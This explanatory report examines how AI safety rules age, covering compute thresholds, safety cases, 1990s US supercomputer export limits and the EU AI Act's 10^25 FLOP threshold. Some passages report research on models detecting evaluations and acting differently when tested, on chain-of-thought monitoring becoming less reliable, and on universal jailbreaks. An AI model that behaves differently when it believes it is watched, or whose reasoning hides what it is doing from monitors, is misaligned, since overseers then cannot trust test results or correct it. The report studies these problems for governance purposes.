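# Keeping AI safety requirements valid as capabilities change

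## What makes an AI safety requirement go out of date?

An AI safety requirement is a rule, threshold or accepted argument that determines what a developer must do before it builds, uses or releases an AI system. Governments write some requirements into law, and companies adopt others as internal policy. Most concern "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because those are the most likely to help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or to act in ways their developers cannot control. Frontier models keep becoming more capable, but a requirement written for one generation usually remains in force when the next arrives.

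### Thresholds, safety cases and oversight

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to a model or a machine. The unit for models is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this count from a processor's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, Nvidia's A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would keep about 530,000 of these chips busy for a week.

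US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required a company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to notify the government, report how it protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity, measured in operations per second. The order is no longer in force, but the European Union's AI Act is, and it sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

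Some safety requirements use training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability, which is harder to measure. Heim and Koessler defend this choice because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify it, and it rises with cost, so the requirements mostly exempt small firms. Direct tests of capability track risk better, but they are harder to run and come later. Heim and Koessler still call compute an "imperfect proxy" and want regulators to use it as an initial filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

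A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence for each step, why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. For AI, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a case with four components:

- The objective fixes what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, it is a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
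- The argument connects the evidence to the objective. Here it is an inability argument: the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question, even if it tries.
- The evidence includes test results, a report from outside red-teamers and the advice of experts on which capabilities would be dangerous.
- The scope gives the conditions under which the rest holds, such as who can reach the model and which safeguards are running.

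This is an illustration, and nobody has a finished example for the hardest cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote in 2024 that it was not yet possible to build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time.

Requirements also need an oversight regime, which is the set of bodies, powers and procedures for setting, checking, enforcing and changing them. In nuclear licensing, for example, the operator drafts a safety case and the regulator comments on early versions. The regulator must approve the final version before the operator gets a licence to build or run the plant.

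### Do X, because we assume Y

All of these requirements have the form "do X, because we assume Y." One is to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because we assume models below that line cannot do enough damage to need watching. Another is to release a particular model to anyone with an account, because we assume it is too weak to help with a mass killing.

A requirement may also depend on an assumption about the world around the model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets deadlines for federal agencies to repair known flaws in their software. A deadline of a few weeks makes sense only if attackers are slow enough that a few weeks of exposure is tolerable.

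The assumption behind a safety requirement can fail while the requirement stays in force, because nothing in the requirement depends on that assumption. An inspector who checks whether the company filed its report or the agency met its deadline may find perfect compliance with a rule that no longer protects anyone, so compliance records don't show that the rule is out of date. Buhl and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of specific rules, which can lock in poor safety practices because regulators find them hard to update.

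A good safety case states the assumptions it depends on, which gives it an advantage over a number written into a statute. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes in its scope a buffer for the capability that a year of better prompting and surrounding software might add. Once the model has used up that buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. A number in a statute, on its own, includes no such condition for replacing it. But written assumptions are useful only if someone checks them later, and Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers were already complaining in 2008 about "shelf-ware", safety cases that sit unread once they have served their purpose.

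### Four ways for the assumption to fail

A requirement can use the right quantity but set the wrong number, which is a level failure. CISA's deadlines for fixing security flaws are an example. Writing for the Taiwanese site iThome, 陳 (2026) reported in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* that the agency had mostly allowed 14 to 21 days for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. In June 2026 it cut the limit for the most serious flaws to three calendar days. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, attributes the change partly to hackers' use of AI.

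Changing the number fixes a level failure, though people may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) emphasises that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of performance with less computation each year. This is a reason to lower a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler accept this point but add that experience may show that many models above the threshold pose little risk, which would be a reason to raise it.

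In a proxy failure, the measure stops tracking the danger, and changing the threshold cannot fully fix it. For example, a developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, but a threshold on training compute does not count that computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup>, a hundredth of the former US threshold, in a model that spends more computation on each answer.

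The hundredfold figure is hypothetical, and inference scaling has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many of the techniques hit plateaus, so a model of GPT-4's level might gain little from most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation. Ansari, writing eighteen months later, nevertheless rejects the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier. The plateaus limit how much a weak model can improve, which somewhat reduces the concern about old models but does less to reduce it for new models just under a threshold.

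Safety cases also depend on proxies, because a model's behaviour in tests stands in for its behaviour in use. That link weakens if the model can tell tests from real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. The audit found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was internally treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Test behaviour has therefore probably become a less reliable guide to behaviour in use, but by an unknown amount.

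A scope failure occurs when the thing a rule governs changes form. For instance, a rule may bind the developer of a trained model while the dangerous capability comes from software that another firm has built around it. Ansari describes how a modestly capable model becomes a powerful agent once someone gives it tools, lasting memory and a loop in which to act. Developers can also compress capabilities that used to need a data centre into small models that run on consumer hardware. Measuring the original model more accurately would not solve this, because the rule applies to the wrong object and often to the wrong company.

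The last type is a safeguard failure, in which a protection that worked on weaker systems no longer works on stronger ones. Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. This fails if the reasoning stops revealing what the monitored model is doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI had just written to the British prime minister that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

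Some safeguards are improving even as others get worse. AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, but needed several hours with the next generation of models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, though it says every system tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Resistance to jailbreaks protects against a malicious user and monitoring protects against the model itself, so progress on one need not carry over to the other. A reviewer therefore has to check each safeguard separately.

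### Too lax or too strict

An outdated requirement can be too lax, failing to cover dangerous systems, or too strict, burdening harmless ones. Heim and Koessler make the same distinction for compute thresholds, where a high threshold may be underinclusive and a low one overinclusive. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives figures for early 2025. It treats 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as the most cautious threshold, though one that may impose unnecessary burdens, and warns that models at 10<sup>25</sup> may already have dangerous capabilities. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would miss those models.

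A rule that is too lax mainly harms the public, who had no part in the decision to release the system. A rule that is too strict first burdens developers, through compliance work and delay, and then their customers. An overly strict rule also tends to reach smaller firms over time because, as Heim and Koessler point out, more actors with modest resources cross a fixed threshold as computation gets cheaper. Regulators must then oversee all these newcomers, and the time they spend on harmless models leaves less for dangerous ones.

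A single rule can therefore be too lax and too strict at once. CISA's June directive (2026) speeds up repairs of high-risk flaws and defers work on low-risk ones, which implies that agencies had been rushing to fix some flaws that could wait while leaving worse ones open for weeks.

A rule that is too lax is probably harder to notice than one that is too strict. A company knows what a needless rule costs it and can lobby for a change, but people put at risk by a weak rule may learn of it only after an accident. This is a reason to lean towards stricter rules when the evidence is poor, as long as they can be relaxed later. Heim and Koessler would let a compute threshold trigger precautionary measures, provided regulators can later remove those that prove unnecessary.

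### How fast each side moves

How long a requirement stays valid depends on how quickly Y changes, and how much harm follows when it goes out of date depends on how quickly someone can change X. One indicator for Y is how long a new capability takes to spread beyond the company that first had it. "Open" models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. Testing has to keep pace, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* indicates the institute's workload. Weapons programs are at the slow end. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviews them every year, most recently in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

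| Process | Pace | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Recent open models match closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier on cyber tasks | AISI |
| Evaluations | More than 30 frontier systems studied in two years, or over one a month | AISI |
| Legislation | EU compute threshold the same in September 2026 as in August 2024, 25 months earlier | Heim and Koessler; Ansari |
| Weapons programs | Over 12 years on average to deliver a capability | GAO |

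The European threshold has not changed in 25 months, long enough at the current gap for open models to catch up with a closed frontier model at least three times. Slow lawmaking only partly explains this, because the AI Act allows the European Commission to update the threshold by delegated act, without the full approval of Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this power as a model for other regulators.

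## What happened when the United States controlled supercomputers by a performance threshold?

The United States regulated computers by a single number long before the European Union set its compute threshold. From 1991 to 2006, the Commerce Department used a computer's theoretical speed to decide whether a company needed a licence to export it. The department wanted to keep computing power away from weapons programs in countries such as China and Russia while letting American manufacturers keep their foreign customers. The threshold repeatedly went out of date, and eventually the way of measuring speed did too.

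### Ratings, tiers and licences

The threshold was set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated a computer's rating from its design, using a formula called composite theoretical performance, and did not have to run any software. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department branch that runs export controls, wrote that such a rating must be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number for each computer. Training compute appeals to AI regulators for similar reasons.

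Each additional processor in a machine counted for slightly less than the first. The GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives manufacturers' estimates for a Pentium III Xeon chip of that year: 1,283 MTOPS for one processor, 2,383 for two and 8,983 for eight, so each additional processor added 1,100. The result was a theoretical peak and did not predict how fast the computer would run any particular program.

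The limit depended on the buyer's country. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, which the GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes:

| Tier | Examples | Rule from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | No licence needed |
| 2 | Latin America, Central and Eastern Europe, parts of Asia and Africa | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | Licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, from 2,000 for military ones |
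| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | Sales essentially banned |

Exporters had to work out whether a customer in tier 3 was civilian or military. GAO thought this was especially hard in China, where sometimes only the US government had the necessary information. Licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, though the new rules may not explain the whole drop. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

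### How the limit moved

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives most of the chronology below, and the GAO's reviews give most of the reasons. The 1992 and 1994 limits were general. The later figures are for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries, and from August 2000 they covered military buyers there too.

| Date announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase | Basis for the figure |
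|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | | Commerce Department's definition of a high-performance computer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold | New technology and a wider range of uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7-fold | Forecast of what would be widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold | Eight-processor Intel machine due in mid-2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold | Mass-market processors due within six months |
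| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold | Eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold | Set as President Clinton called for an end to the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold | 32-processor Intel server due in early 2002 |

Between January 1996 and January 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, which is about 4.8 doublings, or one every 15 months on average. But it stayed at 7,000 for three and a half of those years, and all of the growth came in the other two and a half.

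The 1996 figure came from *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study that Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford University wrote for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. One reason was that the first owners of a model start replacing it two years after it goes on open sale, and the manufacturer may then lose track of the old machines.

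Ordinary products then exceeded the limits. By October 1999, according to GAO, single chips from AMD and Motorola had ratings of 2,130 and 2,469 MTOPS, above the limit for military buyers in tier 3. An eight-processor server was rated at 8,983, above the civilian limit of 7,000 that had applied until July. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limit, many of them would have needed a licence for sale to an office in China.

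Officials tried to keep up by setting each limit just above the performance of a product that was about to appear. The July 1999 limit of 12,300 MTOPS was 49 MTOPS above the estimate for an eight-processor Xeon machine due the following summer. A limit chosen this way could last only until the next generation of chips, so officials raised it three more times within 18 months.

It also depended on the forecast being right, and the January 2002 forecast was wrong. President George W. Bush's administration justified the jump to 190,000 by telling Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. Auditors for the GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) contacted the ten manufacturers the administration had named and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server in May 2002. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because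 they saw little software and no market for such a powerful machine. The administration had relied on what the industry told it, and senior Commerce officials said they lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign supply. Commerce conceded that the market might not have grown as quickly as expected, but maintained that controls had to account for how widespread computing power had become.

The same rule was therefore too strict for ordinary chips in 1999 and too lax for large servers in 2002, at least for a year or so.

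### Clusters

Buyers could get round the licence rule by clustering, which a better forecast would not have prevented. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network and software so that each works on part of a large calculation. The rule applied to individual machines, so a buyer could link many that were below the limit. In May 1999 a committee of industry and government experts that advises the Commerce Department reported clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, built from readily available parts. The civilian limit for tier 3 was then 7,000. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) pointed out that clusters could reach two and a half times the limit even after it had risen to 28,000.

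The government had several years' warning. A 1994 US government study predicted that advances in computing would seriously impair the controls by the turn of the century. In the 1995 study that officials used to set the 1996 limits, the Stanford researchers also named clustering as one reason the controls were becoming less effective.

The US nuclear weapons laboratories told GAO that clusters had drawbacks. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, but the cluster performed at best about a third as well as the leading parallel supercomputers. Running a cluster was also harder than building one because, without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. This would be less of an obstacle in India or China, where skilled labour was cheap. Clusters were also unsuitable for calculations that cannot be split into parts that run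 side by side, and for some battlefield systems that need answers faster than a cluster can produce them.

Experts disagreed about how much these drawbacks mattered. Two offices in the Defense Department told the GAO in 2002 that countries of concern could build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS, and that this made every limit on computers ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration replied that such countries still faced significant obstacles. The evidence suggests that controls on single machines still hindered work that clusters did badly, but did little to hinder other work.

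MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory or move it between components. Experts who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. They still considered the measure usable for a single processor, but advised re-evaluating any such measure every two years. By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer valid, but it stayed in the rules for more than five years after that.

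One reason is that none of the replacements was obviously better. GAO collected twelve ideas, three of which the Commerce Department's advisory committee had already studied:

- Counting processors would have been simple, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor.
- Dividing power consumption by performance, a Japanese environmental measure, gave different results for equally fast machines in different boxes.
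- A standard speed test would have depended on the operating system, and some in the industry expected designers to find ways round it.

None of the three dealt with clustering, and neither did two proposals for a limit that would adjust automatically. Under one, which Sandia National Laboratory analysed, the Commerce Secretary would determine every six months which processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of their performance. The other would have required a licence for any computer fast enough to rank among the 500 most powerful in the world. Both would have kept up with the market, but a government official objected that an index of sales had no connection with national security. Restricting the equipment that links computers would have addressed clustering directly, but manufacturers all over the world already made it.

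### What the 1998 act required

Congress had meanwhile made the limits harder to change. It was concerned that American computers were reaching foreign weapons programs, and it added new rules to the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The rules, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce passed the notice on to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the arms control agency. The exporter needed a licence only if any agency objected in writing within ten days.

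The president could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report that did three things:

- address how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries;
- address all potential uses of military significance for computers at the new level;
- assess the effect of those uses on US national security.

The new level then took effect only after a waiting period, which was 180 days at first. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days, not counting days when either chamber had adjourned for good at the end of a session. Removing a country from the tier 3 list took 120 days, and the act did not allow China or Russia to be removed.

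The wait applied only to the notification level, and presidents could raise the licence limit at once. According to GAO, President Clinton raised the licence limit for tier 3 to 28,000 MTOPS on 30 August 2000 with immediate effect, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. Between those dates, a company selling a 20,000 MTOPS machine to China did not automatically need a licence, but it still had to notify the government and wait to see whether anyone objected.

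How much the delay mattered depends on how fast computers were improving. If their speed doubled every 15 months, as the licence limit did on average, they would have become about 32 percent faster during a 180-day wait and about 10 percent faster during a 60-day wait. The shorter wait therefore helped, but the gain was modest compared with the effect of leaving the licence limit unchanged for three and a half years.

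The act also required the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after its delivery to a tier 3 country. That threshold could not change until October 1999, when Congress tied it to the notification level. By January 2002, about 700 checks were outstanding in China, where the government controlled the schedule of visits. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a Commerce official testified that month that the backlog included machines no longer advanced enough to need controls. The checks were of limited value anyway, because they showed that a computer was where it should be but not what its owner was using it for.

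Most awkwardly, Congress had let the president change the threshold but had written its unit, MTOPS, into the law. In its 2002 reply to the GAO, Commerce maintained that replacing MTOPS would require changing the statute. The law had also affected negotiations in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with military uses. The European Union wanted the group to drop its MTOPS limit on computers. In December 2001, the United States answered that it could not agree, partly because the 1998 act required it to use MTOPS.

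President Clinton recommended repeal as he left office in January 2001, arguing that no meaningful standard for the controls existed. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against an amendment to repeal the computer provisions.

### Uncontrollable or harmless?

Each time a president raised the limit, the main argument was that the government could no longer control computers below the new limit. In his July 1999 report, Clinton also acknowledged that computers at every performance level had significant military uses, so no limit could separate dangerous machines from harmless ones. The Commerce Department added that many weapons-related calculations ran well enough on computers too common to control, and that a fast computer alone would not improve a country's military industry. Manufacturers argued that foreign sales paid for the research that kept American computers,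 and therefore the American armed forces, ahead.

The GAO agreed that computers were getting faster and spreading, but it doubted that they were as uncontrollable as the presidents claimed. In 1998 it found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and that the main foreign manufacturers, in Japan and Germany, faced similar export controls. It also criticised the 1995 Stanford study for giving no empirical support for its conclusion. The researchers had suggested, for example, that sales become hard to track somewhere between 200 machines and several thousand. A year later the GAO noted that neither the law nor the president's report defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", and asked the Commerce Department to define them. Commerce replied that the terms required judgement.

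The more basic objection was that computers could be widely available and still pose a risk. A second Stanford study, which Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer completed in 1998, identified 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's August 2000 report justifying the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS covered 22 of them, by GAO's count. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on computers of between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the new limit had just opened to civilian buyers.

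Some of those 47 may be among the 22 that the president's report covered. The list is also limited as evidence of danger because it records the machines on which people ran a program, which may be much faster than the program needs. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, and scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. To judge the risk, the government had to know which countries could put such computers to military use. The Stanford researchers had asked the US national security agencies for this information but received few answers.

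The Energy Department concluded in June 1998 that fast computers could help China's nuclear weapons program more than those of the other countries it studied, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. In 2001 the department's nuclear security agency reported that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. The administration's report of December 2001 proposed a limit 19 times that level, and GAO found that the report did not discuss what Russia or China might do with the computers.

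In the best answer to the GAO's criticism, the State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but denied that they changed the conclusion. It argued that clusters could do the same work as controlled machines in the vast majority of cases, and that some of the controlled countries might be among the best at building them. The GAO had called the controls ineffective for this reason in 2000. It replied that clusters were slower and took more effort, and that unrestricted sales let users avoid both drawbacks by buying finished machines.

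Both sides could be right, because a computer can be dangerous even if it is impossible to keep from a rival. If so, the missing security analysis matters more, because a government that cannot stop a rival from obtaining a computer needs to know what the rival could do with it and how to respond. In 2000 the GAO asked the Defense Department to determine what countermeasures were necessary. The GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that the executive branch had still not done this.

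By then the Defense Department was openly calling the full analysis impractical because military applications were so numerous and computers changed so fast. That may well be true of a list of every possible use. But GAO observed that the president had not told Congress this in his report, which gave no indication that the administration had asked for relief from the requirement. Nothing in the act blocked an increase if the supporting report was incomplete, and the limits went up anyway.

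### Adjusted peak performance

In 2004 the Commerce Department convened the panel of experts that the GAO had recommended four years earlier, and the panel agreed to replace MTOPS. The United States and Japan then proposed adjusted peak performance, a measure based on adjusted floating-point operations. The Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously in December 2005, although the State Department had told the GAO in 2002 that they would not accept a measure of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into US rules in April 2006. The 1998 act still refers to MTOPS, so the statute was apparently less of a barrier to the change than officials had believed.

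The formula adds up the contributions of a computer's processors:

APP = W<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub>

R is the peak rate at which a processor adds and multiplies floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The weights correct a bias in MTOPS, which had overstated the performance of machines built from ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers. The new licence limit for tier 3 was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a weighted teraflop is a trillion adjusted operations per second.

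Figures from the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide show that the formula counts only the fastest single server in a cluster that uses an industry-standard network. An AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 gigahertz completes two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion per second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops. A Cray XT3 supercomputer, which joins 4,096 such processors through a custom network, is rated at 6.39, more than eight times the limit. If a buyer instead put 4,096 equivalent processors into 1,024 ordinary servers and linked them by Ethernet, the rating would be 0.00624, less than a hundredth of the limit.

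The new measure left out ordinary clusters, as the Commerce Department had already done when applying MTOPS, so it did not solve the problem of clustering. The exclusion is defensible, because a licence requirement for groups of common servers would have been nearly unenforceable, and a narrower rule could let regulators concentrate on specialised machines that few companies make. But an export's rating was no longer much of a guide to the total computing power that a foreign weapons laboratory could assemble.

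The choice of 0.75 was no better documented than earlier limits had been. GAO could not reconstruct how the agencies had derived the number from their data. Officials had relied partly on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, whose entries come from owners and manufacturers. Commerce defended the list as reliable and said the Defense Department had compared it with its own test results. Since 2002 the government had attached extensive conditions to licences for 29 computers, and under the new limit companies could export 28 of them to countries such as China without a licence or conditions.

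The new limit also had to be raised. The Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to increase it, but the president's report on the change did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to the official rule summary in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

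## Does the European Union's compute threshold still identify the riskiest models?

The European Union also relies on a single number to decide which products need extra scrutiny, but it counts the total computation used to train a model, whereas the US limit measured a machine's speed. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" for risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the many products built on a model.

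The threshold still covers the most capable models, but it now also covers many far less capable ones. It misses some smaller models that outperform anything available when the EU set it.

### Why 10<sup>25</sup>, and what follows from it

Early drafts of the Act regulated AI systems by their use. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models because ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the legislative process. Negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023.

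The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model to reach it. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The threshold is about half that amount, so it included little besides GPT-4 and a few contemporaries, such as Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

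The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises whenever the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source developers can be exempt from some of the Act's ordinary duties but not from these, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

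The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

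A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge describes the criteria as qualitative and discretionary, with the burden of proof on the provider. The Commission compares the model with "the most advanced models", a standard that rises over time. Rebutting the presumption for an ageing model should therefore get easier each year, but the provider still has to make the argument and wait for an answer.

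The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It weighs criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after such a decision. The Act relies on this power to cover small but dangerous models, but the Commission can use it only if someone notices the model first.

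### How many models are above the line?

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes were trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and another 22 that probably fall below that threshold but that it cannot rule out.

Where a developer has published the details, Epoch can calculate the computation with a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and then adjusting the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

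Many developers keep secret how much compute they used to train their models. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch labels nine of the 33 entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. In its wider database, it warns that a speculative figure may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

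The AI Office can demand compute figures from providers, so it has to guess less, but it still has to check those figures. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate compute, from the model's parameters or from the hardware used. It also discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, especially those a company never declared.

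The count of 33 is too low for December 2026, because the list contains nothing newer than mid-2025. It omits xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere names as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* found that developers announced roughly two models above the threshold each month in 2024. If that rate merely continued, the total would now be near 70.

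In spring 2026, two secondary reports from Tech Jacks Solutions gave different counts of models above the threshold, both attributed to Epoch. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* reported 12 "notable" models in April. Twelve days later, the number was above 30, according to *The 44x Problem*. The difference may be due to new releases or a change in method.

New releases cannot explain the jump, since Epoch had already counted more than 30 models by June 2025. The higher figure matches Epoch's list, which includes low-precision and speculative estimates and counts a base model and its fine-tuned versions once. No published list supports the lower figure. It may have started as a count of companies, since the 33 models come from 12 developers, but that is a guess. Tech Jacks Solutions' numbers deserve little weight, because it also attributes to Epoch a figure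 of 44-fold annual growth in training compute, when Epoch's own figure is about fivefold.

### Why training compute tells regulators less each year

A compute threshold works well if models trained with similar amounts of computation have similar capabilities. Developers have weakened that link in several ways.

Better algorithms and data let a developer get better performance from the same amount of computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year. The estimate had a wide range, from five to 14 months.

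Models of similar age also differ in how well they perform for a given amount of training compute. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, although it was actually trained with 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. It was below the EU threshold but performed like a model above it. DeepSeek-v2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times its actual compute.

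Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between a model's training compute and its capabilities. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, whereas in reinforcement learning it attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. The Act counts the computation used for reinforcement learning, because its preamble includes all methods meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. But an operation spent on reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one spent on pre-training.

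Figures published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 show how much a model can improve with little extra training. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, and about 147,000 more, or 5%, to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1. The score on a well-known American mathematics contest for school students rose from 39% to 80%. By the formula above, V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so R1's total training compute, including the extra 5%, was only about a third of the European threshold.

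Part of R1's gain came from the long chains of reasoning it writes before answering, and the threshold does not count the computation this takes. Computing capacity for this kind of use is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips had grown 2.6-fold.

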